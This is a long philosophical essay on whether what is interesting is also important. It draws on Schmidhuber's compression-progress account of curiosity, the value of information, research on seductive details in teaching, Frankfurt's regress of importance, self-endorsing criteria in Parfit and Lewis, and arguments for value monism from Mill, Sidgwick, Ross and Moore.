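| Pure noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pattern he already knows | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Pattern he is learning | 1,000 | 700 | 200 | 40 | 40 |

His description of the noise never gets shorter, so he saves nothing and the noise bores him. His description of the familiar pattern is already very short, so he saves nothing there either. With the pattern he is learning, he saves 300 bits in the first hour, 500 in the second, 160 in the third and none in the fourth. The pattern interests him most in the second hour, when he saves the most. By the fourth hour he finds it as beautiful as he ever will, but it bores him.

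Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, earned a reward whenever their predictions were wrong. Such a program could spend all its time on noise, where its predictions would always be wrong, so in 1991 he rewarded programs for improving their predictions instead.

Silvia and Schmidhuber both hold that people find things interesting when they are neither too easy nor too hard. In Schmidhuber's example, a listener choosing a song should avoid one he has just heard ten times and one too strange to follow. But interest depends on feeling able to understand in Silvia's theory, and on actual progress in Schmidhuber's. Someone reading about a conspiracy may feel that he is coming to understand it when he is only collecting exceptions.

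Neither theory accounts for what is at stake. Schmidhuber separates the reward for curiosity from external reward, such as the penalty a robot gets for bumping into a wall. He says the real goal of many systems is to solve external problems, and he recommends curiosity because he thinks it generally helps, setting aside cases where it does harm. Someone could still argue that interestingness is the most important thing, perhaps because it is itself interesting, but Schmidhuber's theory alone would not establish this.

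### What a fact is worth to a choice

To measure how much a fact matters to a choice, one has to know how good or bad the possible outcomes are. Decision theorists use the expected value of information. This is the expected value of the best choice a person could make after learning the fact, minus the expected value of the best choice he could make without it:

VOI = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[V(a) | s] − maxₐ E[V(a)]

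Here s is something he might learn, P(s) is its probability, a is an action he could take, and V(a) is the value of the result.

A smoke alarm is a good example because it has only two states, silent and sounding. Suppose the chance of a fire on any night is 1 in 10,000, and a man loses 1,000,000 units if he sleeps through a fire and 500 if he spends the night in the garden. Without an alarm, he sleeps indoors, because his expected loss there is 100 and his loss in the garden is a certain 500. With an alarm that sounds whenever there is a fire and never otherwise, he goes outside only when it sounds. His expected loss falls to 500/10,000, or 0.05, so the alarm is worth 99.95 units a night. If it also gave a false alarm on one fireless night in a hundred, it would still be worth about 95.

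On Schmidhuber's measure, the same alarm scores almost nothing. Recording whether it sounded takes at most one bit a night, and because it is nearly always silent, an efficient code needs only about half a bit for a whole year. A man who already knows how rare fires are can't shorten the record further, so he makes no compression progress. When the alarm does go off, it adds about 13 bits to the record and contains no new regularity, but he still needs to respond to it.

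A chess problem is the other way round. Someone may work for an hour on a mate in four before seeing that one quiet rook move answers a dozen defences. Twelve lines of play that he had been trying to remember separately now follow from one idea, which is considerable compression progress. But unless there is a prize, the information has almost no value for his decisions, because no choice he makes away from the board depends on it.

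The value of information is not a complete measure of importance, though. If astronomers discovered an asteroid that nobody could deflect, the news might have little value in this sense because it would change few choices that mattered much, but the impact could be as important as anything that has ever happened. The measure also depends on who is choosing, since the alarm is worth a great deal to the man in the house and nothing to someone in another town.

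Some discoveries are both interesting and important. John Snow's idea that cholera spread through water explained many scattered deaths and gave people a reason to change where they drank. But the alarm and the chess problem show that something can have one quality without the other.

### Seductive details

Teachers often liven up a dull lesson with a striking story. Psychologists call such additions seductive details if they are interesting but unimportant to the lesson. In *Effects of 'Seductive Details' on Macroprocessing and Microprocessing in Adults and Children*, Garner, Gillingham and White (1989) gave twenty adults a three-paragraph text about differences among insects. Half of them read a version that included seductive details. When asked for the important information, those readers were significantly worse at including the three main ideas. They did about as well as the others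 at using differences mentioned in the text to match pictures of animals. They also rated the text no more interesting overall than the others did.

Tislar and Steelman (2021), in *Inconsistent seduction*, report that 93 per cent of readers who weren't given the details named all the main ideas, compared with 43 per cent of those who were. If each group had ten readers, these can't be percentages of readers. They are probably percentages of the main ideas recalled, since ten readers with three ideas each could recall up to 30, and 28 and 13 out of 30 are 93 and 43 per cent.

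Garner and her colleagues ran a second study, with 36 seventh graders. Students who read the details did worse than students whose text left out the details and repeatedly signalled the main ideas. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference came from the details and how much from the missing signals.

*Verbal ability and the processing of scientific text with seductive detail sentences* gives more direct evidence about attention. Its 81 participating students spent longer on the seductive sentences than on the rest of a 967-word text, and remembered them better. Students with high and low verbal ability showed much the same pattern.

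Later experiments have also found some harm on average. In Rey's 2012 meta-analysis, which Tislar and Steelman summarise, seductive details lowered recall by 0.30 standard deviations across 34 studies. If scores follow a bell curve, an average reader with the details would recall about as much as someone at the 38th percentile of readers without them. The details also lowered transfer, the ability to apply the material to new problems, by 0.48 standard deviations across 21 studies. A 2020 meta-analysis of 58 papers by Sundararajan and Adesope put the harm at 0.37 in studies that tested only recall and 0.41 in studies that tested both recall and transfer. It found no significant effect in the six results that tested only transfer. But individual studies disagreed. Of the 39 Rey counted, 11 supported the effect, 13 had mixed results and 15 did not support it.

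Some of the original effect may have come from length, since the version with seductive details was nearly 40 per cent longer. The harm also seems to depend on how writers present the details. Eitel and colleagues found harm only when learners had not been told that the details were irrelevant. Harp and Mayer found that moving the details to the end of the passage reduced the effect. Stating the lesson's aims raised scores in general but did not reduce the effect. Readers who already know the subject well may be less susceptible. Tislar and Steelman matched their details for length and reading level and gave 132 undergraduates a lesson on plate tectonics. They found no consistent harm, and on the recall test the effect appeared only when the lesson stated its aims, which they had not expected.

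Researchers also disagree about how the harm occurs. In *Seductive details hamper learning even when they do not disrupt*, Kienitz, Krebs and Eitel (2023) distinguish diversion, in which learners think harder about the details than about the lesson, from disruption, in which they try and fail to fit the two together. Diversion is closer to confusing the interesting with the important, because the interesting sentences take attention that the important ones need.

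"Important" in these experiments means important to the lesson, a very small domain, so one can accept the results without thinking that the lesson's subject, such as insects, matters much. We may learn as much from how researchers prepare the texts as from the results. In several studies they asked people to rate sentences separately for interest and importance, and some sentences rated high on one and low on the other. So people can tell the two apart fairly well when asked, though usually nobody asks them.

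### When interest is evidence

Interest may still be some evidence of importance. In *Interest and Interests*, Silvia (2001) calls interest a capricious emotion with few immediate uses, but thinks it serves people's long-term goals by building knowledge and a range of skills. Schmidhuber assumes that someone who can explain the past better will predict the future better, and cites experiments in which rewarding a program's curiosity helped it collect external rewards faster.

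The strength of this evidence depends on how often unimportant things are interesting too. Suppose one topic in ten is important, and people find 60 per cent of the important topics interesting but only 30 per cent of the others. Then an interesting topic has about an 18 per cent chance of being important. That is nearly double the original chance, but most interesting topics are still unimportant.

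Interest is probably most useful when nobody can yet estimate the stakes. Mathematicians studied prime numbers for centuries with little practical purpose, and cryptographers now rely on them. But people remember cases like this better than the puzzles that led nowhere. Once someone can work out what depends on a thing, as with the smoke alarm, they have much less reason to consult their curiosity.

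Another argument for a link is that interesting experiences are themselves valuable. The philosopher Lorraine Besser and the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi defend the psychologically rich life, which is full of varied and interesting experiences, as a good life in its own right. If such experiences are valuable for their own sake, an hour with a chess problem is worth something even if nothing comes of it. This seems plausible, and a hedonist could accept much of it by counting the pleasure of being interested. But it is the experience that is valuable for its own sake, and the problem is important only to the extent that it gives people such experiences. A house fire may also be fascinating to watch, but any value in that fascination is a tiny part of why the fire matters.

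### Would it matter if it were dull?

One way to separate the important from the interesting is to ask whether a thing would still matter if it were dull. Sewers pass this test easily, since most people find them dull but would be in serious trouble without them. The chess problem mostly fails. The test is harder to apply to novels and films, because a dull version would lose the experience that made them worth having. Their interest is part of their value, so it is fair to count it, but for no more than the experience is worth.

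Of the usual candidates for the most important thing, survival is the easiest to separate from what is merely interesting. Human extinction would matter just as much if its cause were tedious, such as a slow decline in crop yields. Happiness is also fairly easy to separate, since a contented life can be extremely dull to hear about. Knowledge is harder, because people who call it the most important thing usually seem to be thinking of interesting examples, such as evolution or the structure of the atom. Tide tables are knowledge too, but few people would call them valuable for their own sake, and they matter mainly because sailors need them.

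## Whether the most important thing must itself be important

Someone who says that sewers matter can explain that they prevent disease, and that disease makes people suffer and sometimes kills them. We can still ask why suffering and death matter. Each answer seems to depend on something else being important, so it isn't obvious what could make the most important thing important. Some people go further and think that the right criterion should rank itself first when someone uses it to judge criteria.

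### Frankfurt's regress

In his 2004 lectures, Frankfurt turns the child's questions into an argument that nothing is important in itself. It goes roughly like this:

1. If everything would be exactly the same with a thing as without it, the thing is not important.
2. So a thing is important only if it makes a difference.
3. But some differences are too trivial to count.
4. So a thing is important only if it makes an important difference.
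5. So nobody can know whether a thing is important without already knowing how to tell whether the difference it makes is important.

Step 4 leads to a regress because it also applies to the difference a thing makes. Suppose a town closes a bridge. The closure is important only if it makes an important difference, such as making ambulances ten minutes late. But the delay is important only if it makes an important difference, such as the death of a patient who would otherwise have lived. Her death must then make an important difference too, and so on without end. Frankfurt concludes that claims about what is inherently important would have to rest on something other than further claims about inherent importance.

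So far, a normative realist could agree with him. The disagreement is over where the questions stop.

### Something important in itself, or a circle

On the website AskPhilosophers, Gentzler and George (2005) discussed whether a person could be important "period", and not just important to somebody. Alexander George argued that being important to something gives a life no value unless that thing has value too. He said that he is important to the tiny organisms living on his skin, but that this doesn't make him feel very important. He thought that if the value of each thing lay in its importance to something else, nothing would really be important.

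Many people would explain human importance by appeal to God and stop there. George found this unsatisfying because God's judgments are not arbitrary, so if God judges people to be important, they must already be important. Anyone who accepts that God is important, period, also accepts that it makes sense to call something important in this way, and then a human being might be too.

Something important in itself would stop the regress, as an exception to step 4. But this would work equally well for a hedonist who said that happiness was important in itself and for a scholar who said the same of knowledge, so the regress doesn't help us choose between them.

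Jyl Gentzler replied that the regress goes on forever only if it never turns back on itself. She would be content to belong to a group of people, and perhaps dogs, who were important to one another, though she didn't think it would be enough to be important only to herself. This seems fine as an account of being important to someone, but as an account of being simply important, it resembles two companies whose only assets are shares in each other. Gentzler could answer that people and dogs, unlike shares, can enjoy themselves and suffer. That is a good answer, but then their enjoyment and suffering stop the regress, and the circle isn't needed.

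A different circle may arise when someone asks how to live. Fermandois (2021), in *Harry Frankfurt, el amor y la vida buena*, explains Frankfurt's view that a person needs criteria to compare ways of living, but that choosing the criteria already answers the question. Fermandois also describes the German philosopher Ursula Wolf's comparison with advice to take up a sport for one's health. That advice makes sense because people already know what health is, whereas someone who asks what would help him live well doesn't have a clear idea of what he is trying to achieve. Wolf regards this as a difficulty, but Fermandois agrees with Frankfurt that it makes a direct answer impossible. Fermandois would approach the question through narrower ones, such as what love contributes to a life.

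"Impossible" may be too strong. Doctors presumably began with a rough idea of health and improved it as they treated patients. A rough idea of a good life might also be enough to start with.

### What people care about

Frankfurt stops the regress at what a person actually cares about. That the person cares is a psychological fact, and nobody has to show that the caring is important too. If a woman loves her brother, his operation is important to her because of what it may do to him. She doesn't need to prove that he has special merit. Frankfurt thinks parents find their children valuable because they love them, and not the other way round. He allows that importance might depend on what a person would care about if properly acquainted with it, but that would still be a fact about the person.

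Suikkanen finds a gap in the argument. Step 5 is about what people can recognise, while Frankfurt's conclusion is about what is important. Even if people can recognise important differences only by relying on what they already love, there might be important differences that they can't recognise.

Suikkanen compares this with evidence for beliefs. Some Japanese soldiers held out on Pacific islands until the early 1970s because they dismissed every sign that the Second World War was over as enemy propaganda. The evidence was good, even though their beliefs kept them from seeing that. Similarly, a man might have a reason to love something even though nothing he loves now would lead him to see that reason.

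Frankfurt could reply that the soldiers could be wrong about a fact, the state of the war, while loving something isn't an attempt to match a fact. The comparison would then assume what he and Suikkanen disagree about. But Suikkanen doesn't claim to have proved that anyone has reasons independent of love. He also points out that people's loves could be open to correction without any external standard, since a person might love different things if he were better informed and more consistent. His objection therefore seems to show that the regress doesn't prove Frankfurt's conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true.

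Suikkanen has another, less convincing objection. Someone who begins to love something without a reason to cannot, it seems, get reasons from that love, because one would need "reasons in" to get "reasons out". But if every reason had to come from an earlier reason, the regress would start again, and nobody would have any reasons, including people who don't share Frankfurt's view.

### Final value as the place to stop

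The realist has a simpler solution. On Kahane's account, step 4 should say that a thing is important only if it makes a large enough difference to final value. If the closed bridge deprives the patient of twenty happy years, and those years would have been good for their own sake, the explanation can end there. The realist doesn't have to say what important difference they would have made, because the claim is that they would have been good, not important.

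The word "large" refers to an amount of value, so it doesn't reintroduce importance. The regress therefore ends after one step, from importance to value.

Frankfurt also distinguishes value from importance, but he concludes that a judgment of value can't settle what a person should care about. He says that people reasonably take no interest in many things they consider valuable, because those things don't fit into their lives. Kahane and Frankfurt may both be right, since Kahane is explaining what it is to be simply important and Frankfurt is explaining what it is to be important to someone. The regress could stop in different places for these two kinds of importance.

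Korsgaard would still object that realists answer the last "why?" with an expression of confidence, as she argues in *The Sources of Normativity* (published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values). Her example is Thomas Nagel, who admits to being "somewhat handicapped by the fact that I find it self-evident" that pain gives people reasons. Korsgaard sees nothing wrong with confidence, but someone who has begun to doubt whether he really has an obligation gets little help from hearing that obligations exist.

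Her criticism seems fair, and it would apply to anyone who simply announced that happiness or knowledge had final value. But it doesn't revive Frankfurt's regress, because the doubter is now asking whether something is good, not what important difference it makes.

Kantians, including Korsgaard, have also argued that whatever gives other things their value must itself be valuable. In *Why Must We Treat Humanity With Respect?*, Ridge (2005) reconstructs the argument as follows. Things are good because rational agents choose them, so the goodness of everything else depends on rational agency. Whatever the goodness of everything else depends on must be good unconditionally, so rational agency is good unconditionally.

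Ridge rejects the middle premise. Even if things were good only because somebody had an inclination for them, it wouldn't follow that inclinations are good, and they might even be bad. Kant himself held that every rational being would wish to be completely free of them. Ridge adds that the argument starts from the premise that nothing is valuable unless someone rationally values it, but concludes that something has value that doesn't depend on this condition. He compares this to arguing that because everything has a cause, there must be a first thing without one.

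If Ridge is right, the same mistake is easy to make about importance. Perhaps nothing would be important if nobody cared about anything, or if nothing were good or bad. It doesn't follow that caring or goodness is important, let alone the most important thing.

### The search for something that points to itself

Will Newsome's forum post *The Truth Points to Itself, Part I* makes a stronger demand. Newsome recommends asking about a hard question before trying to answer it, which he calls going "meta". So he asks what makes him think it important to know what the most important thing is. Then he asks whether whatever makes him think so is itself important, and what makes that important. He pictures each thing as pointing to another, and wonders whether the chain leads to something that points to itself and how much the answer depends on the path taken.

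Newsome says he asks the question partly because it is interesting, as chess problems and jigsaw puzzles are. This leads him to ask what makes anything interesting, whether to humans or to other beings, such as imaginary aliens devoted to sorting pebbles into prime-numbered heaps. He looks for an answer in Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress, which he also finds interesting. Interestingness therefore seems to pass the test, because it is itself interesting. But Newsome doubts that it is the most important thing and thinks he hasn't gone meta enough. In the comments, he hints that later parts might defend a kind of theism.

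A commenter objected that the same style of reasoning had led other people to choose "complexity" or "universal instrumental values" (things that are useful for almost any purpose) as the ultimate goal. He thought Newsome might end up with another of these, or with something more promising, such as a goal based on what people would want after further reflection. Another commenter doubted that compression was a good guide to what matters. Anyone can make endless compression puzzles from one template, and they soon become tedious. Physicists also care a lot about the number of dimensions of space, even though it takes only a few bits to write down.

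The argument also moves rather quickly from what causes a question to what would answer it. A man may ask the time because he is bored, but his boredom doesn't answer the question. Similarly, curiosity may lead Newsome to ask what is most important, but the answer could still be clean water.

It is also not very remarkable for a property to apply to itself. Abstractness is abstract, and nobody takes this as a sign that it is important. To rank first by its own standard, interestingness would have to be more interesting than everything else, and some people find other subjects more interesting. Even if it did rank first, on Schmidhuber's theory it would not stay there, because a thing stops being interesting to someone who has nothing more to learn about it. It would be odd if the most important thing stopped being the most important once people understood it.

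### When criteria judge themselves

Numbers make Newsome's metaphor of pointing clearer. Suppose a society could adopt happiness, survival or knowledge as its criterion of what matters most. Each row of the table uses one criterion to score, out of 100, how well things would go if the society adopted each of the three. The scores are invented and can only be meaningfully compared within a row.

| Scored by | If people adopt happiness | If people adopt survival | If people adopt knowledge |
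|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| Survival | 40 | 90 | 65 |
| Knowledge | 30 | 45 | 95 |

Survival and knowledge are both self-endorsing criteria, because adopting either one scores highest by that same criterion. They can't both be the only correct criterion, so being self-endorsing isn't enough to make a criterion correct.

People would be happiest if they adopted the knowledge criterion, perhaps because those who think about their own happiness all day are seldom very happy. If a good relaxation course raised the happiness of people who adopt the happiness criterion from 60 to 75, adopting that criterion would also be best by its own standard. But it is hard to believe that such a course could change which criterion is correct.

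The rule "obey this rule above all" would do better than any of them, because adopting it scores perfectly by its own standard and adopting any rival scores nothing, whatever the facts are. But the rule requires nothing else, so it can't help anyone decide, for example, whether to build a sewer.

Derek Parfit argues in part one of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a criterion like happiness in the table does not refute itself by telling people not to aim only at it. He discusses the theory that each person should aim to make his own life go as well as possible. In one of his examples, Kate is a writer who cares so much about her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked less hard, but she would do so only if she cared less about her books, and then she would find her work boring. So if happiness is what makes a life go well, the theory tells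 her not to become someone who aims only at her own happiness.

Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should make themselves believe some other theory. If people succeeded, nobody would believe the self-effacing theory, but he denies that this would make it false. He imagines that Satan rules the universe. Satan can't change which theory is best, but he knows which it is, and he makes belief in it have effects that are bad by that theory's own standard. The best theory, whatever it was, would then imply that people should not believe it.

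This seems to refute the idea that a correct criterion must endorse its own adoption. Some philosophers would still count self-effacement as a defect in a morality, because they think a morality must be one that everyone could openly accept. That requirement concerns what a morality is for, and someone who only wants to know what is most important needn't accept it.

### Lewis on methods that recommend themselves

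The philosopher David Lewis seems to reach the opposite view about methods of prediction. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), he considers methods for drawing conclusions from samples, which people can also use to estimate how accurate each method and its rivals are. He calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and he thinks it would be unreasonable to adopt one that isn't. If a rival is more accurate by the method's own estimates, someone who trusts the method should switch to the rival. Lewis compares this to a consumer magazine, *Consumer Bulletin*, advising its readers to buy *Consumer Reports* instead. A later reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, describes immodesty as "a condition of stable trust".

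But Lewis also says that immodesty is "too easy to come by", and one of his results shows how little it can be worth. The methods he compares come from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. With balls of two colours, they estimate the proportion of red balls in a bag as

(m + λ/2) / (n + λ)

where n is the number of balls drawn so far and m is the number that were red. The number λ sets how strongly the method leans towards an even split. If λ is 0, the method ignores that possibility and takes the proportion in the sample to be the proportion in the bag. Lewis proved that, on certain assumptions, exactly one of these methods is immodest. *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, a response by Spielman, explains that Lewis would take a pilot sample and use it to find the immodest method, with accuracy measured by average squared error. Unfortunately, the immodest method is sometimes the one with λ =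 0.

Suppose, for example, that someone draws five balls from a very large bag and all five are red. With λ = 2, his estimate of the proportion of red balls is 6/7. If r is the true proportion, the value of λ he should expect to be most accurate is the expected value of r(1 − r) divided by the expected value of (r − ½)². Calculated with λ = 2, these are 3/28 and 4/28, so he should switch to λ = 0.75. But if he repeats the calculation with λ = 0.75, the best value is about 0.26, and with 0.26 it is about 0.09. The results approach 0, the only value of λ that the calculation leaves unchanged. With λ = 0, he is certain that every ball in the bag is red. If that were so, a method with λ = 0 would never make a mistake, so he expects it to be perfectly accurate.

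This closely resembles Newsome's procedure of following a chain until something points to itself, and here it leads to certainty after five balls. Lewis concluded that it would not be reasonable to adopt λ = 0 and that the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy, needed another look. So even where immodesty is necessary, it isn't sufficient.

Parfit and Lewis can both be right, because they are considering different kinds of recommendation. People want an inductive method to be accurate, so if a method estimates that a rival is more accurate, then by its own estimate it falls short in the respect that matters. When the happiness criterion gives its best score to adopting knowledge as the criterion, this means only that people would be happier if they adopted it, not that knowledge is the better criterion. Similarly, if *Consumer Bulletin* rated magazines by how well they kept off the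 rain and recommended a larger one, its readers would have no reason to distrust its ratings of toasters.

So a criterion of importance doesn't have to rank its own adoption first. Lewis's objection would apply, though, to a criterion for judging which criteria are correct if, by that criterion, a rival were more likely to be correct.

Korsgaard describes a related test, reflective endorsement, which she finds in Hume and Bernard Williams. Hume thought morality comes from human sentiments, so on Korsgaard's reading he should ask whether people have reason to be glad of those sentiments and to let them govern what they do. Morality passes if people still endorse its claims once they know the true theory of why they have moral beliefs. Hume also says in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that the moral sense gains force when it reflects on itself and approves of its own origins. On its own, that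 approval would be about as weak a justification as the one provided by the rule that commands obedience to itself. But morality could fail the test of whether it is good for the people who have it, because that test also involves their other interests.

### Being the standard and meeting it

Some of the appeal of self-endorsement may come from treating a standard as one more thing to measure. Until 1960, the metre was officially the length of a particular metal bar in Paris. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein says that this bar is the one thing nobody can call either one metre long or not one metre long. He thought this was because people measured other things against the bar, not because it had any extraordinary property.

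In the same way, a hedonist might say that happiness is what people use to measure importance, so it makes no sense to ask how important happiness is. This would be a good reply to someone who insists that the criterion must itself be important, but the hedonist would have to give up the claim that happiness is the most important thing.

Saul Kripke thought Wittgenstein was wrong to say that we can't call the standard metre bar one metre long. The bar was about 39.37 inches long, so Kripke asked why it wasn't one metre long. A hedonist could similarly say that happiness is important by its own measure, because each bit of happiness adds to the total. But neither view helps to show that happiness is the right measure. People could have chosen a bar of any other length as the standard, and it too would have been exactly as long as itself.

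In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that, whatever definition of "good" someone offers, people can still sensibly ask whether the thing it describes is good. For example, they can sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, even though it would be silly to ask whether pleasure is pleasant. He concluded that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant", and that no other definition would work either.

Moore's main example is close to Newsome's idea. It defines "good" as "what people desire to desire". Moore says that people can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, and that they would understand this question as easily as the original one. So appealing to a second-order desire doesn't settle what is good. Similarly, Newsome's test establishes that interestingness is interesting, but people can still ask whether interestingness is important.

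Moore's argument is weaker as an argument about what things are than about what words mean. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was H₂O all along. Importance might likewise turn out to be the same as some other property, even though the words differ in meaning. But chemists had to discover what water was by experiment, and could not have done so by checking whether H₂O applied to itself.

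*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to the realist philosopher Timothy Williamson, raises a similar question about action. It argues that if what people ought to do is simply a matter of fact, knowing that fact does not settle what to do. Frankfurt has a similar worry about morality. A music teacher might be convinced that preventing extinction is the most important thing and still have to decide whether to leave her job.

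## Arguments that everything valuable is one kind of thing

A realist can end a series of "why does that matter?" questions by naming something good for its own sake, but this leaves open how many such things there are. Questions about a vaccine might end at the suffering it prevents, and questions about a friendship might end at the friendship itself. Value monists think all such questions end at the same kind of thing. A hedonist would say that the vaccine is a means to less pain, and that an evening with a friend is good because enjoying it is a form of pleasure. Most of the famous arguments for monism are arguments for happiness, though some would support another candidate equally well.

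### Mill's umpire

John Stuart Mill, the Victorian utilitarian, argues in *A System of Logic* that there can be only one ultimate standard. If there were several, the same action might be right by one and wrong by another, and people would need "some more general principle as umpire between them". For example, a doctor may find that it would be more honest to give a frightened patient the bad news today but kinder to wait. If neither honesty nor kindness is decisive, she seems to need a more general principle to choose between them.

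But a way of settling conflicts between values need not itself be one of the values. The doctor could follow the rule "be honest unless it would do serious harm", which settles her problem without being a third thing she values. The city council can settle its conflicts by adding up its scores for health and schooling. Mill more or less allows this in the first chapter of *Utilitarianism*, where he asks for either one fundamental principle or a definite order of precedence among several.

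Mill also considers the view that people have a moral sense by which they know both what the principles are and how to rank them. He replies that even a moral sense would cover only morality, so people would still need a standard for the rest of life. That seems fair, but a standard for the whole of life could also be a rule for combining several values. Mill's argument also gives no reason to choose happiness as the standard over knowledge or survival, and he simply declares his conviction that it is happiness. He also assumes that every conflict has an answer, which some pluralists deny.

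Having a single value wouldn't end conflicts anyway. In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill says that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity, so even someone who values only happiness needs a way to choose between a fine poem and a large lunch. Mill relies on the preferences of people who know both kinds of pleasure. If experienced judges are good enough for that choice, a pluralist can ask why they aren't good enough to choose between honesty and kindness.

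### Whether people desire anything but happiness

In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill argues that happiness is the only thing good as an end. He thinks nobody can prove claims about ultimate ends in the ordinary way, and that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. He reasons that each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to all people together. To show that nothing else is good as an end, he must also show that people never desire anything else for its own sake.

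Critics have long objected to Mill's comparison between desire and sight. People prove that an object is visible by seeing it, but "visible" means that people can see a thing, whereas "desirable" means that it is worth desiring, and people desire many things that aren't. This would be a serious objection to a strict proof, but Mill speaks only of evidence, and what people want after long experience is surely some evidence of what is worth wanting. His claim that people want nothing but happiness is much harder to defend.

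Mill admits that people desire virtue for its own sake, and that some people desire money that way too. He says money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and people want it for what it will buy. But a miser comes to want the money itself, and may want it even more as he loses interest in spending it. According to Mill, money has then become part of the miser's happiness, as virtue has for people who love virtue.

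This could mean two things. Mill usually says that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain. If he means that here, he is claiming that people want virtue or money only because having it is pleasant or lacking it is painful. That seems to be false of some people. A father who buys life insurance wants his children to have enough to eat after he dies. No doubt he enjoys thinking that they will. But if a salesman offered him a pill at half the price that gave him the same pleasant belief but left his children no money, he would turn it down, because he wants his children to eat.

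Alternatively, "happiness" might mean a whole made up of whatever a person wants for its own sake. The children's dinners are then part of their father's happiness, and Mill's claim can't be false, because the meaning of "happiness" has been broadened to fit whatever people want, as it was with the novelist and her book. But a pluralist needn't object to the claim. Mill says that the ingredients of happiness are very various and that each is desirable in itself, which is roughly what pluralists believe.

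Mill seems to shift between these meanings. He says that whether people desire only what is pleasant is a question of fact that careful observation of oneself and others can answer. He then says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are "two different modes of naming the same psychological fact". Observation might conceivably reveal this, but Mill also calls the alternative impossible, and it is hard to imagine a report he would accept as a counterexample.

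Mill expects the objection that people with fixed purposes carry them out without any thought of pleasure. He agrees that they do, but attributes this to habit. Will grows out of desire, he says, and can then continue without it. This is often true, as with a retired baker who still gets up at four. But it lets Mill account for every awkward case. If a nurse takes pleasure in her work, he can count the work as part of her happiness, and if she continues without pleasure, he can say she is acting from habit.

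### Sidgwick's challenge

Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* defends the same conclusion without Mill's psychology, but it also contains about as good an argument against hedonism as hedonism's opponents have produced. Sidgwick grants that a man may prefer knowing a painful truth to half believing a comfortable fiction. If the man later learns that the "truth" was false, he will think he chose wrongly, although this discovery doesn't change how the experience felt. So he preferred a relation between his mind and the world rather than a state of mind.

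Sidgwick notes that the term "conscious life" could be widened to include relations such as knowing the truth. He sees that this would add truth, beauty and freedom to the list of ultimate goods, not reduce them to happiness. Mill's description of such goods as parts of happiness makes this easy to miss.

Sidgwick still rejects the longer list. When he thinks about it "in a cool hour", he finds that he can justify caring about truth or freedom only by what they do for the happiness of sentient beings. This won't do much to persuade readers who reflect just as calmly and disagree. He also argues that common sense praises knowledge and the other ideal goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. He points out that people are most impressed by science when it has practical benefits, and that both sides of the vivisection debate generally argued in utilitarian terms. But people who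 valued knowledge and happiness separately would also be most impressed by research that supplied both.

Sidgwick ends by arguing that people need a standard for comparing truth, beauty and happiness, because they have to choose between truth and beauty and decide how much pain either is worth. He says he has looked for a systematic alternative to happiness and can neither find nor construct one. This is a more modest version of Mill's umpire argument, since Sidgwick doesn't claim that another standard is impossible.

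The challenge is reasonable, but needing a standard doesn't show that there is one. A pluralist could also offer rates of exchange between values, such as how much pain to accept for a given amount of knowledge. If a person's choices were consistent enough, one could put them all on a single numerical scale, though that alone wouldn't show that she valued only one thing.

It isn't even clear that happiness meets the challenge. Sidgwick dislikes the coarse associations of the word "pleasure" and uses it to mean any desirable feeling. But then we can't tell which of two feelings is more pleasant without knowing which is more desirable, and we needed the standard to determine that. Like Mill, Sidgwick relies on a judge instead of the measure he promised, and he leaves the decision to whoever has the feeling, at the time they have it.

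### Keeping pleasure the same

We can test a proposed single good more directly by holding its amount fixed and changing something else. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross compares two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is virtuous and one where everyone is vicious. If pleasure were the only good, the two worlds would be equally good, which Ross thinks is plainly false. A hedonist may object that virtue makes people happier, so the amounts couldn't be equal. Ross answers that the virtuous world could have more pain from disease and other natural causes, which would offset the extra happiness.

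He applies the same test to knowledge, comparing two worlds that are equal in virtue and pleasure but differ in how well people understand the universe. His claims for knowledge are fairly modest, however. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he thinks that knowledge as a mere condition of the intellect is no better than pleasure, and is better only when it fulfils a desire to know.

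The hedonist can fairly doubt whether anyone keeps the pleasure equal when imagining such cases. People who try to picture a world of cruel neighbours probably can't help picturing the victims. This may be easier to avoid in a smaller case, where two astronomers enjoy their careers equally, but one has a true theory and the other has a false one, and nobody ever discovers the error. Many people would say that the first had something the second lacked, though perhaps not very much.

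Survival and knowledge do even worse on this test as candidates for the only final value. Two civilisations could each last a million years, one content and the other in constant pain. Two scholars could know the same amount, though one had toothache for forty years. Few people would say that the two civilisations were equally good, or that the two scholars' lives were.

Another test, based on the strict view of intrinsic value that *Value Theory* describes, is to imagine a universe containing only the candidate and ask whether it would be good. If machines kept ten billion people alive forever in dreamless sleep, humanity would survive, but it is hard to see what good that would do. Pleasure does much better, since a universe with one contented animal seems better than an empty one. But the test can mislead if a thing's goodness depends on its circumstances. Ross thought that pleasure taken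 in cruelty was bad, but we couldn't tell that a pleasure was cruel if we imagined it without the victim.

Moore's *Principia Ethica* gives a more general reason for caution, which is that the value of a whole may differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Moore calls such wholes organic unities, and his main example is the appreciation of something beautiful. In invented numbers, a painting in a sealed vault might be worth 0 and a vague pleasure with no object might be worth 2, while enjoying the painting was worth 10. If the viewer stopped enjoying it, the value might fall to 0. That would show that the pleasure was necessary for the value, but not that it was the only good thing there, as a hedonist might conclude.

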